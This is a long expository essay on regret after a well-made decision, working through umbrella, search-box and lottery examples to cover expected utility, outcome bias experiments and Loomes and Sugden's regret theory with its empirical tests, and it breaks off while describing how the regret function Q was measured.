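# Regret after a sound choice: why the best option can disappoint once a better one is found

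## How the best choice can turn out not to be the best

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, organisation or machine) should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard advice is to pick the option that does best on average, given what the agent wants and how likely the agent thinks each result is. An agent can follow that advice correctly and still learn afterwards that another option would have turned out better. People in that position are often dissatisfied, and economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this dissatisfaction is.

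### An umbrella in numbers

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone going for a long walk who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and can either take an umbrella or leave it behind. These two options are the menu, the set of options open to the chooser at the time of choice. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but means carrying it, an outcome worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it.

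Then the sky stays clear. Taking the umbrella was the best choice ex ante, given what the walker knew before choosing, but leaving it would have been worth twice as much ex post, given what the walker knows afterward. The walker made no mistake in reasoning and should carry the umbrella again if tomorrow's chance of rain is also 0.6.

The utility numbers do more than rank the outcomes. If the three outcomes were worth 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now win by 4.4 to 4. Adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive amount, changes no verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to the standard theory, compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same heat from different starting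 points. So no point on the scale marks where satisfaction begins, and a utility of 5 does not mean "fairly content", nor does 0 mean "neither pleased nor displeased".

### Four discoveries that look alike

On the dry path, the walker discovers that they could have got 10 rather than 5 by leaving the umbrella behind. Whether going back to drop it would still help depends on how far the walk has gone. If going back reduces the value by 2, the walker ends up with 8 and should turn round. If it reduces the value by 6, or if the walk is over, the walker can no longer do better than 5.

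News can also come earlier, while the weather is still uncertain. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, distinguish this interim stage, when some data have arrived, from the ex post stage, when no uncertainty remains. Suppose the walker is at the door when a new forecast lowers the chance of rain to 0.3. Leaving the umbrella behind now has an expected utility of 7, and it is sensible to put the umbrella down.

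The case is different when an option turns up that was not on the menu. Suppose a shop beside the path opens that morning, after the walker has set out, and sells a light raincoat worth 9 in any weather, after subtracting its price. The walker could not have got the coat by choosing differently at the door. If the shop still has one, the menu has grown and the walker should buy it. If the last one has just gone, the walker has missed a coat they never had the chance to buy. A coat forgotten in the walker's own cupboard is an awkward case in between, because the walker could have worn it but could hardly have considered it. Whether the walker chose less than the best depends on whether that coat was on the menu, and the utility function does not settle that.

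The chosen option can also fall short of its estimate, even when no alternative would have done better. Suppose the umbrella leaks, so that a rainy walk with it is worth 3 instead of 5. Leaving it at home would still have been worse, at 0. The walker cannot undo the shortfall on this walk but can correct the estimate for the next one. With the leak included, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, just under the 4 for leaving it, so the walker should leave it at home next time or mend it.

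Finally, someone else may have done better. A neighbour walks past, dry and with both hands free. If the neighbour simply left an umbrella at home, the walker could have done the same, and seeing the neighbour only makes that forgone option more obvious. If the neighbour came by car and the walker doesn't own one, the walker could not have chosen the better outcome, though it may become available later if the walker buys a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when utility measures one person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare it with another person's. The walker can judge the neighbour's position on the walker's own scale, but cannot tell who is better off by comparing their two scales.

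If the walker can still switch to the better option without giving up too much, the walker's own utility function now ranks switching first. The dissatisfaction is then easy to understand, because the walker can act on it. It is more puzzling when the option is out of reach, because the walker still minds even though the choice was right and nothing more can be done. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an economic model of choosers who expect to be judged in hindsight, allows for this case. A decision-maker in the model can feel a sense of loss while remembering what she knew and recognising that her choice was optimal on that information.

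### Regret, disappointment and envy

The word "regret" covers both a number and an emotion, and arguments on this subject go wrong quickly when the two run together.

Regret is the utility of the option that turns out best minus the utility of the option taken. *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (Halpern, 2013) defines it separately for each state of the world and always relative to a menu, the set of available options. The regrets in the umbrella example are as follows.

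| | Utility if it rains (0.6) | Utility if dry (0.4) | Expected utility | Regret if it rains | Regret if dry | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

As a feeling, regret is distress at seeing that things would have turned out better if one had chosen differently. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, defines it similarly and adds that the person may realise this or merely imagine it. *Once bitten, twice shy*, an article on regret and choice switching, also notes that people can feel regret without observing the better outcome. The number and the feeling can therefore differ. A walker who never looks up at the sky may have a regret of 5 and feel none, while one who wrongly imagines that another route would have been lovely may feel a good deal of regret even though the difference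 is zero.

Disappointment is distress that the chosen option turned out worse than expected, whatever the other options would have given. If the walker carries the umbrella on a dry day, the result is the expected 5, but leaving it would have been better, so there is regret without disappointment. Carrying the leaky umbrella in the rain yields 3 instead of the expected 5, but the alternative was worse still, so there is disappointment without regret. A walker who leaves the umbrella and gets soaked has grounds for both, because the result is 0 instead of the expected 4, and carrying the umbrella would have yielded 5. In the gambling studies that *Counterfactual Evaluation of Outcomes in Social Risk Decision-Making Situations* describes, researchers study regret by showing participants the results of both the chosen and the unchosen gamble, and disappointment by showing them only the chosen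 gamble's result. This separates the two emotions imperfectly, since a participant who sees one result can still imagine that the other gamble paid more.

Envy is distress at someone else's better outcome, whether or not the envious person could have had it. In *Interdependent Utilities*, Bault, Coricelli and Rustichini (2008) treat envy as the social counterpart of regret that also involves a loss of rank.

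Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, set out to challenge what they describe as the mainstream view that regret is linked to free choice and responsibility. In two studies, each with 336 participants, they presented a character facing an important career decision. They varied whether circumstances forced the choice, whether it turned out well, and how long ago it had happened. When the character chose freely, participants attributed strong regret only after a bad outcome. When circumstances forced the choice, participants attributed strong regret whether the outcome was good or bad, regardless of how responsible the character seemed.

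That is decent evidence about how widely people apply the word, but weaker evidence about the emotion, since the participants were rating what a fictional character would feel. Someone with no alternative also has zero regret in the numerical sense. The forced chooser is sad about missing a preferred option that was never really open, whereas the walker could have left the umbrella at home.

### The same choice, scored two ways

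It might seem that an agent who hates regret would choose differently from one who simply wants utility. With a fixed menu and definite probabilities, this is not so. A walker with a perfect forecast would take the umbrella on rainy days, leave it on dry ones, and average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The expected regret of either option is that 7 minus the option's own expected utility:

expected regret of taking = 7 − 5 = 2

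expected regret of leaving = 7 − 4 = 3

The 7 is the same in both lines, so lowering the second number by one raises the result by one. The option with the least expected regret must therefore be the one with the most expected utility. Lim and Park prove this for statistical decisions in general, because the benchmark does not depend on the decision-maker's rule and so cannot affect which rule is best. Halpern describes the same equivalence as well known.

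The expected regret of 2 that remains even for the best choice is the most that a perfect forecast would be worth to the walker, since it would raise the average from 5 to 7. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) connects regret to the classical theory of the value of information in this way. The expected regret of an optimal choice therefore measures how much the agent did not know, rather than how badly the agent chose.

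The equivalence holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent can assign a single probability to each state. Suppose the walker has no idea how likely rain is, and judges each option by its worst regret. Taking and leaving the umbrella then tie at 5. Now suppose the walker could also wear a heavy oilskin, worth 8 in the rain and 0 in the sun. The best outcome in the rain rises to 8, so the worst regret of leaving the umbrella also rises to 8, while that of taking it stays at 5. Adding the oilskin therefore breaks the tie in favour of the umbrella, even though the walker will not choose the oilskin, whose own worst regret is 10. If the walker uses the original 0.6 probability of rain, adding the oilskin does not change the choice, because its expected utility is 4.8 and the umbrella's is 5.

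Even then, adding the oilskin raises the perfect-forecast average from 7 to 8.8 and the expected regret of taking the umbrella from 2 to 3.8. Nothing else about the walk has changed, but the benchmark depends on which options are available. If distress grows faster than the gap in payoff that causes it, as some versions of regret theory assume, an agent who wants to avoid distress may choose differently.

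Within those limits, two agents can behave identically but score themselves differently. One uses the utility it obtained, while the other subtracts the utility of the best option from that amount, so its score can never be above zero. In *Choice begets regret*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, bryjnar (2018) shows how much the two scores can differ by imagining three people with the same preferences but different opportunities. John, the uneducated child of subsistence farmers, takes over the family farm and gets 100, but would have got 110 by starting his own farm. Kim, a farmer's child with an education, becomes a clerk and gets 150, but could have got 200 as a lawyer. Liam, whose parents are professionals in a rich country, becomes a well-paid software developer and gets 300, but could have got 1000 by running a spaceship company.

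Their regrets are 10, 50 and 700. Liam has three times John's utility but by far the most regret of the three, because he had the most options. bryjnar adds that lawyers existed while John was farming, but John could only envy them. Having more options turns envy into regret, because the person could have chosen the better life.

The example assumes that Liam could simply have chosen to run a spaceship company. Hardly anyone who sets out to do that succeeds, and if 1000 was only a remote chance, it should be averaged with all the ways the attempt could have failed. His regret might then be quite small. But the arithmetic holds for any longer menu with a better best option, as long as the person's gain in utility is smaller than the rise in the benchmark.

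Liam's utility function does not determine whether he should be pleased with his 300 or sorry about the missing 700. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness, so on their view the 300 already accounts for any misery over the spaceship company. Most decision theorists now take utility to measure preference, and preferring one outcome to another does not determine how a person should feel on getting the less preferred one. The feeling can be included in the description of the outcome, as in "software developer, and sorry about it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the chooser's situation that matters to her. Including regret in the outcome still does not determine whether the regret is warranted.

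There are five main views of dissatisfaction with a well-made choice. Some hold that it is an error, because the chooser did everything the available information called for. Others count it as a real drawback that should be weighed in the decision from the start. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives this idea a general form by letting utility depend on what the other options would have yielded as well as on what the chosen one did. A third view is that regret can be a fitting response to lost value, since the forgone good was worth having even if it was right to give it up. A fourth, statistical view is that an agent choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and so gets less than it expected. Finally, Bault and colleagues view regret as a learning signal that records how past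 choices compared with the alternatives and helps the agent value its options better next time.

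## The view that regret over a well-made choice is a mistake

Some people argue that regret over a sound choice is a mistake because it makes someone suffer as if they had chosen badly. On this view, the walker who carried an umbrella through a dry day has nothing to regret.

Some philosophers have held older and broader versions of this view. According to Philosophy Now's *On Regret*, Spinoza and Nietzsche thought the painful side of regret unnecessary and even irrational, since people ought to embrace life's ups and downs. The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner argued in 1992 that it is unreasonable to regret even the bad things one has done. The view discussed here is more modest, holding only that the careful walker has no reason for regret. Someone who ignored the forecast out of laziness may well regret it.

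### A good search misses things

The walker knew both options at the door. More often, people have to search for their options, and because searching takes time or money, they stop before examining them all. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out when a searcher should stop. In his economic model, Pandora faces several closed boxes. She knows the odds of each box's possible rewards, pays a fee for every box she opens, and can stop at any point and keep the best reward she has found.

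Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, also known as its reservation value. This is the amount already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. Take a box that holds 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and that costs 5 to open. A searcher who already has z would gain 100 − z if the box is full and nothing if it is empty, so the break-even amount satisfies

0.2 × (100 − z) = 5

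which gives z = 75. Someone with less than 75 should open the box, and someone with more should leave it shut. When there are several boxes, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward in hand is above the reservation value of every box still closed.

A searcher holding 80 should therefore stop. Opening the box would leave them with 95 one time in five and 75 the other four times, an average of 79. But one time in five, the box they left shut held 100, and opening it would have left them 15 better off. To never miss a 100, they would have to open such a box every time. That costs an average of 25 in fees for each 100 found, which is only 20 more than they already had, so a searcher who never misses one is searching too much.

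Even the best order of search can look foolish afterwards. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies for the same job and will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 on average and omega alone 19.7. But the department should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the department can stop at once, whereas if alpha came first and saved only 55, it would still be worth trying omega. Omega fails four times in five, though, and a manager looking back will then wish the department had gone straight to alpha.

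In both cases the plan allowed for the bad result. By the searcher's own odds, one shut box in five would hold 100, so finding 100 in one of them is no reason to think the rule was wrong.

Most people can't do these calculations, and often nobody knows the odds. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that economists assumed an "economic man" with clear and ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to work out which option was best. He proposed satisficing instead, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide that $300,000 is enough and accept the first offer that meets it. If a buyer with $340,000 turns up a week later, the seller has missed a better price but has still done what they set out to do.

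But satisficing gives the seller a weaker defence than Weitzman gives the searcher. The searcher can show that holding out for more would not have been worthwhile on average, while the seller can only point to the $300,000, which may have been too low. If sellers on the same street keep getting $340,000, the seller should probably have aimed higher. Most people would also still prefer the extra $40,000, even if they found $300,000 acceptable.

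### Pain that buys nothing

Bleichrodt and Wakker (2015), in *Regret Theory: A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives*, argue that regret harms the chooser for no good reason when all the odds were known. In their example, the chooser picks either a risky act or a safe one, and a numbered ball drawn from an urn determines what each act pays. The risky act pays nothing on ball 11 or ball 100. The safe act also pays nothing on ball 11, but it does pay on ball 100. Someone who chose the risky act therefore gets nothing in either case, but regrets the choice only if ball 100 is drawn.

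Whether they draw ball 11 or ball 100, the chooser reasoned the same way beforehand and has the same amount of money afterward. They learn nothing about the urn from either ball, because they already knew what was in it. The only difference is what the safe act would have paid, and the chooser can no longer get that money. Someone who draws ball 100 and feels regret is worse off than someone who draws ball 11, and the extra distress has no benefit.

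This argument gives a good reason to want to be rid of regret, but it gives weaker support to the claim that regret is mistaken. There was a better option on ball 100 but not on ball 11, so regret reflects a real difference between the two cases even if it does no good. To show that regret is a mistake in the stricter sense, one would have to find a false belief in it.

### Taking a bad result for a bad decision

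Whether regret involves a false belief depends partly on how we define regret. A book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out a narrow definition on which regret is always about one's own choices, with the example of a traveller who took too long to pack and missed a flight. That traveller did make a mistake. If regret always includes the thought "I chose wrongly", the careful walker's regret involves a false belief. But the walker may only be thinking "the other choice would have turned out better", which is true. People can easily move from the true thought to the false one, and psychologists have found that they do something very similar when they judge other people's decisions.

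In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) looked for cases in which people judge a decision by its result even though the result is no evidence of the decision's quality. Results often are evidence, since it is reasonable to suspect a poor decision if a patient dies and nobody knows what the surgeon knew. Baron and Hershey therefore gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities.

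In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 medical cases. One was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

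Their third experiment is more relevant to regret because it also varied what the forgone option would have paid. Forty participants used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate choices between gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In each of the four pairs of cases below, the person in the story received the same money in both versions, which differed only in whether the gamble they had passed up would have won.

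| Option taken (it paid out in every case) | Gamble passed up | Average rating if that gamble would have lost | Average rating if it would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| 25% chance of $200 | 20% chance of $300 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

Participants rated the same decision about 5 points lower on average when the forgone gamble would have won. The result of the chosen option had about twice as large an effect, at 10 points.

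Outcome bias can lead people to prefer the worse decision-maker. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks for both of them, and each would get $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown composition. Some read that the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, than after a red one. But when the classmate won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

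The medical cases were tested on only twenty students, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could repeat a rating they had given to the other. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

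It is less clear that people are wrong by their own standards. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although those seven showed the bias too. In the replication, only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they also rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). But most of the other participants thought that outcomes should count, so their ratings fit a standard they accepted. Showing that they are mistaken requires an argument against the standard itself, such as the one from search, because an experiment cannot settle whether outcomes should count.

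These ratings also differ from regret because the participants judged other people's decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that they did not test how people judge their own. They suspect that people who judge themselves by results become smug when they succeed and self-reproachful when they fail, which is plausible. But a person can also judge their own decision correctly and still be sorry, like the decision-maker in Cheung and Wang's model who feels a loss while recognising that she chose well. Outcome bias is a good reason to distrust the thought "I chose badly" after a bad result, but it is no argument against the regret of someone who never had that thought. The only remaining objection to that person's regret is Bleichrodt and Wakker's, that it hurts them for no good reason.

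### If the feeling will not go away

Loomes and Sugden (1982) proposed one of the first versions of regret theory, in which people take foreseen regret into account when they choose. They reject the charge of irrationality because, in their view, only choices can be rational or irrational, not experiences. If ball 100 will hurt more than ball 11, the chooser has to live with that as with any other consequence.

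This seems too simple as a general account of feelings, because regret depends on what a person thinks, and people can sometimes correct their thoughts. A walker who stops believing that they should have known the sky would clear may well feel better. But the outcome-bias experiments suggest that such correction has limits. Baron and Hershey questioned eight students, and the four who said that outcomes had not influenced them had all rated successful decisions higher. Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding the confusion is not enough to remove it, and suggest reviewing a decision from the point of view of the person making it at the time. Some evidence suggests that this kind of exercise helps. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which the bias shrank when people first paid attention to the decision-maker's intentions. The feeling may be harder to change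 than the judgement, and Philosophy Now dismisses attempts to override natural reactions by reasoning as "a little too idealistic".

Another reply is that real choices are seldom like the urn. People usually have to estimate the odds, and they can learn from an option they passed up that their estimate was off. Weitzman notes that the search model leaves out this kind of learning. Suppose the searcher isn't sure of the 0.2, and it seems equally likely that boxes from this supplier hold 100 three times in ten or only one time in ten. The searcher has 78 and rightly leaves the first box shut, but then learns that it held 100. The higher rate is now three times as likely as the lower one. The chance that another box from the same supplier holds 100 is therefore 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25, and its reservation value is 80. The searcher should open it, even though leaving the first box shut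 was not a mistake.

Someone who thinks regret is a mistake can accept this lesson without accepting that the distress is warranted. The searcher needs to know that the box held 100, but can do the arithmetic without feeling bad. The urn and box examples can't show whether people would pay attention to what they missed if it didn't hurt, because that depends on how humans learn.

Even if people can't switch regret off, those who call it a mistake can still say that it is a poor guide to whether a choice was sound. Two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, but that person can trust the ruler. Similarly, a walker can regret carrying an umbrella under a clear sky and still take it the next time the forecast gives a 0.6 chance of rain.

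People who hold this view must concede, however, that foreseeable distress can change which choice is best. Suppose the searcher holding 80 again knows that the box has a 0.2 chance of containing 100, but also knows that somebody else will open it in front of them if they stop. Seeing a missed 100 would cause them distress worth 10, though they wouldn't mind wasting the fee. Stopping is now worth 80 − 0.2 × 10 = 78 on average, while opening the box is still worth 79. Opening it is therefore better than staying to watch, even if the searcher ought not to feel that distress. If they can, they should stop and leave the room before anyone opens the box, which keeps the full 80 as long as not knowing doesn't bother them too.

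## The view that foreseen regret should count in the decision

The searcher who opens a box rather than watch someone else find 100 in it is counting foreseen regret against leaving the box closed, much as the fee counts against opening it. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory, which applies this reasoning to every choice between uncertain options. David Bell published a very similar theory the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, which proposes that people may give up some money to avoid learning that another option would have been better.

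Regret theory grew out of doubts about the standard theory, according to Sugden's *The history of 'Regret Theory'* (2015). During a tea break, Loomes asked why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, to prefer A to C as well. Sugden replied that he didn't think it had any real justification, and the theory they later wrote allows people to violate it.

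### Adding regret to utility

Loomes and Sugden start from what they call choiceless utility, C, the utility a person would get from an outcome that came to them without their choosing it. They then add an adjustment, R, for how the outcome compares with the forgone one. R is negative (regret) when the forgone option would have been better and positive (rejoicing) when it would have been worse.

Suppose one option gives x and the other gives y in some state of the world, and let d = C(x) − C(y). Choosing the first option yields C(x) + R(d), and choosing the second yields C(y) + R(−d). The advantage of the first over the second in that state is therefore

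Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Swapping the two options only changes the sign, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). To compare two options A1 and A2, the chooser works out this advantage in each state s_j, multiplies it by the state's probability p_j, and adds up the results. A1 is at least as good as A2 when

Σ p_j Q[C(A1(s_j)) − C(A2(s_j))] ≥ 0

If Q is a straight line, doubling the gap between two results doubles its weight. The sum is then a multiple of the difference in expected utility, so the theory leads to the same choices as standard expected utility theory. Its distinctive predictions come from a Q that is convex for positive gaps, so that doubling a gap more than doubles its weight. Bell's formula, as Koch and colleagues present it, has this property. It sets R(d) = 1 − e^(−λd), with λ above zero, so that regret over a gap hurts more than rejoicing over an equal gap pleases. Q(d) is then d + e^(λd) −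 e^(−λd), which gets steeper as the gap grows.

In the original umbrella example, regret makes no difference to the choice. The walker risks a regret of 5 either way, and rain is more likely than sun, so taking the umbrella wins whatever the shape of Q. But suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 12 instead of 10. Taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, at 5 against 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. The possible regret from taking it has risen to 7, though, while the possible regret from leaving it is still 5. If Q(d) = d^1.5, the two sides are

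for taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5^1.5 = 6.7

for leaving it: 0.4 × 7^1.5 = 7.4

The walker now leaves the umbrella at home and accepts a slightly worse average in order to avoid the larger regret.

### Three bets that go round in a circle

At the 2015 conference session where Sugden spoke, the economist Han Bleichrodt used three options to show how regret theory can violate transitivity. A draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what each option pays.

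| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18 bet | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| £8 bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose that C(x) = x^0.8 and that Q(d) = d^1.5 for positive gaps. The choiceless utilities of £18, £8 and £4 are then 10.10, 5.28 and 3.03, and £0 is worth 0. The chooser compares the options two at a time:

| Comparison | For the first option | For the second option | Winner |
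|---|---|---|---|
| £8 bet or £18 bet | 0.3 × 5.28^1.5 = 3.64 | 0.3 × 4.82^1.5 = 3.17 | £8 bet |
| £18 bet or sure £4 | 0.3 × 7.07^1.5 = 5.64 | 0.7 × 3.03^1.5 = 3.69 | £18 bet |
| Sure £4 or £8 bet | 0.4 × 3.03^1.5 = 2.11 | 0.6 × 2.25^1.5 = 2.02 | Sure £4 |

So the £8 bet beats the £18 bet, which beats the sure £4, which beats the £8 bet. If Q were a straight line, there would be no cycle. The £8 bet would come first with an expected utility of 3.17, and the sure £4 would be slightly ahead of the £18 bet, with both at about 3.03.

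The cycle arises because a bet's largest gap depends on which option it is compared with. Someone who takes the sure £4 and then sees ticket 12 has £4 instead of £18, a gap of 7.07. That gap is large enough for the £18 bet to beat the sure £4, even though the sure £4 does better on 70 tickets out of 100. Someone who takes the £8 bet and sees the same ticket has £8 instead of £18, a gap of only 4.82, so the £18 bet loses to the £8 bet.

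The choice also depends on which tickets pay. Suppose the £8 bet pays on tickets 31–90 instead of 1–60. Its prize and odds stay the same, but it now pays nothing whenever the £18 bet wins. The gap on tickets 1–30 grows to 10.10, and the comparison now favours the £18 bet by 9.63 to 7.28. Under expected utility theory, moving the winning tickets in this way could never change a choice.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

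The cycle offers an explanation for preference reversal, a puzzle that psychologists reported in 1971. The economist Peter Wakker illustrated it with two bets, a 0.31 chance of $16 and a 0.97 chance of $4. Most people choose the likely $4, but when researchers ask what each bet is worth in cash, most people put a higher value on the chance of $16. This seems to make no sense, because people who prefer more money should choose the bet they think is worth more.

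Regret theory's answer is that people price a bet by comparing it with a sure amount, but choose between two bets by comparing them with each other. With the C and Q above, the £18 bet is as good as a sure £5.06 and the £8 bet is as good as a sure £3.94, yet the same person takes the £8 bet when offered both. The prices and the choice each follow from the regrets in their own comparisons, so the person hasn't changed their mind or made a mistake.

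Wakker said in 2015 that regret theory and its successors were still the only tractable quantitative theories that could accommodate these reversals. But fitting the pattern doesn't prove that regret causes it. People may use different mental procedures to price a bet and to choose one. Sugden recalls that when Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists who discovered the reversals, visited in 1983, she thought he and Loomes would have known regret wasn't the real explanation if they had run any experiments. They ran their first one the following May.

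### The Allais paradox depends on the draw

Regret theory also has an explanation for the Allais paradox, the best-known failure of expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, cite a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran in the 1970s with amounts in Israeli pounds. People first chose between a certain 2,400 and a gamble with a 0.33 chance of 2,500, a 0.66 chance of 2,400 and a 0.01 chance of nothing, and 82% took the certain 2,400. In the second choice, between a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

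The second choice is made by removing a 0.66 chance of 2,400 from both options in the first. Since both options lose the same thing, an expected utility maximiser who takes the safer option in the first choice should also take it in the second.

Whether regret theory gives the same answer depends on how the draws work. Suppose one ticket decides the payoff of both options in the second choice. On tickets 1–33 the riskier option pays 2,500 and the safer one 2,400, on ticket 34 only the safer one pays, and on the rest neither pays. The gaps between the two payoffs are then the same as in the first choice, where the big regret was missing 2,400 on ticket 34. With the C and Q used above, the safer option comes out ahead in both choices by about five to one.

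If each option instead has its own draw, the 2,500 can come up when the safer option pays nothing, which happens with probability 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.218. The reverse happens with probability 0.34 × 0.67 = 0.228. Both options carry a large possible regret, and the riskier one comes out ahead by less than 1%. Regret theory therefore predicts that the paradox should appear when people think of the two draws as separate and disappear when one ticket visibly decides both. Expected utility theory can't produce the paradox in either case, so researchers can test the two theories against each other.

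### Moving the tickets without adding columns

Early experiments seemed to support the idea that it matters which tickets pay. In one by Loomes (1988), which Bleichrodt described at the 2015 session, participants compared a bet that paid some prize on tickets 1–40 with one that paid £12 on 60 tickets, and had to find the prize that made the two equally good. Their mean answer was £17.52 when the £12 bet paid on tickets 41–100, and £22.58 when it paid on tickets 1–60, overlapping with the other bet.

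An expected utility maximiser would give the same answer both times, since the £12 bet has a 0.6 chance of winning in each case. Regret theory predicts a higher answer when the bets overlap, because the prize is then less of an improvement on what the other bet would have paid. The C and Q above give £16.82 and £22.10, which is very close.

The layout of the questions could also explain the difference, without regret playing any part. The table for the first question showed the £12 in one column, for tickets 41–100. The table for the second showed it in two, for tickets 1–40 and 41–60. If people give more weight to a prize that appears twice, the £12 bet will look better in the second table, and they will demand a larger prize from the other bet. Economists call this an event-splitting effect.

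Starmer and Sugden tested the two explanations separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects* (1993). They concluded that event-splitting was largely responsible for the apparent regret effects in earlier experiments, which weakened the case for Sugden's own theory. Humphrey ran further tests in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (1995), with both complete and incomplete information about the odds, and also found in favour of event-splitting. In a later discussion paper, Humphrey notes that experiments in 1989 and 1991 had found many people making choices that cycled in the direction regret theory predicts, but that Starmer and Sugden had since suggested event-splitting and the framing of the questions as alternative explanations.

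*Salience or event-splitting* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024) tested the Allais prediction directly by giving 296 students in Beijing three versions of the paradox, one with the same odds and relative prizes as Kahneman and Tversky's. Every student made choices with both a shared draw and separate draws. About half of them saw an extra column in the table when the draws were separate, as in earlier studies, while the rest always saw five columns.

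With five columns throughout, separating the draws lowered the frequency of the Allais pattern by only 1 percentage point on average. Changing the number of columns added 34 points. The effect of separating the draws varied between versions. It raised the frequency by 11 points in the version based on Kahneman and Tversky's, as regret theory predicts, but lowered it by 14 in another. Regret theory isn't much use for predicting choices if it is right for one set of prizes and wrong for another.

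Event-splitting effects don't appear in every experiment, however. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) asked people to value a lottery with a 0.4 chance of 30 and a 0.6 chance of 20. Showing the 0.6 chance as two separate 0.3 chances of the same prize hardly changed the valuations. But those participants were valuing one lottery on its own. The regret experiments ask people to compare two options column by column, so an extra column may count as an extra point in favour. Whatever causes event-splitting effects, the experiments that controlled for them found much less regret.

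### Measuring Q

Most of these experiments assumed that Q was convex and checked whether people behaved accordingly. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured its shape instead. They also made sure every option paid a different amount in each state, so event-splitting could not affect the results.

The researchers began by finding sums of money that were equally spaced in utility. Each participant compared two bets. One paid €200 with probability 1/3 and €100 otherwise, and the other paid a larger amount with probability 1/3 and €40 otherwise. The computer adjusted the larger amount until the two bets were about equally attractive. That amount replaced the €200, and the participant repeated the exercise. Each increase made up for the same drop from €100 to €40, so each was worth the same in utility, whatever the shape of Q. Starting from €200, the median amounts were €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and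 €1,220.

The next stage used these amounts to compare gaps of different sizes. One bet paid €200 with probability p and €390 otherwise, and the other paid €610 with probability p and €200 otherwise. The second bet is two steps ahead with probability p, and the first is one step ahead the rest of the time. If a two-step gap counts exactly twice as much as a one-step gap, the bets are equally good when p is 1/3. If Q is convex, the two-step gap counts more than twice as much, so p would be lower. The median p was 0.40, so the two-step gap counted only about one and a half times as much as the one-step gap.

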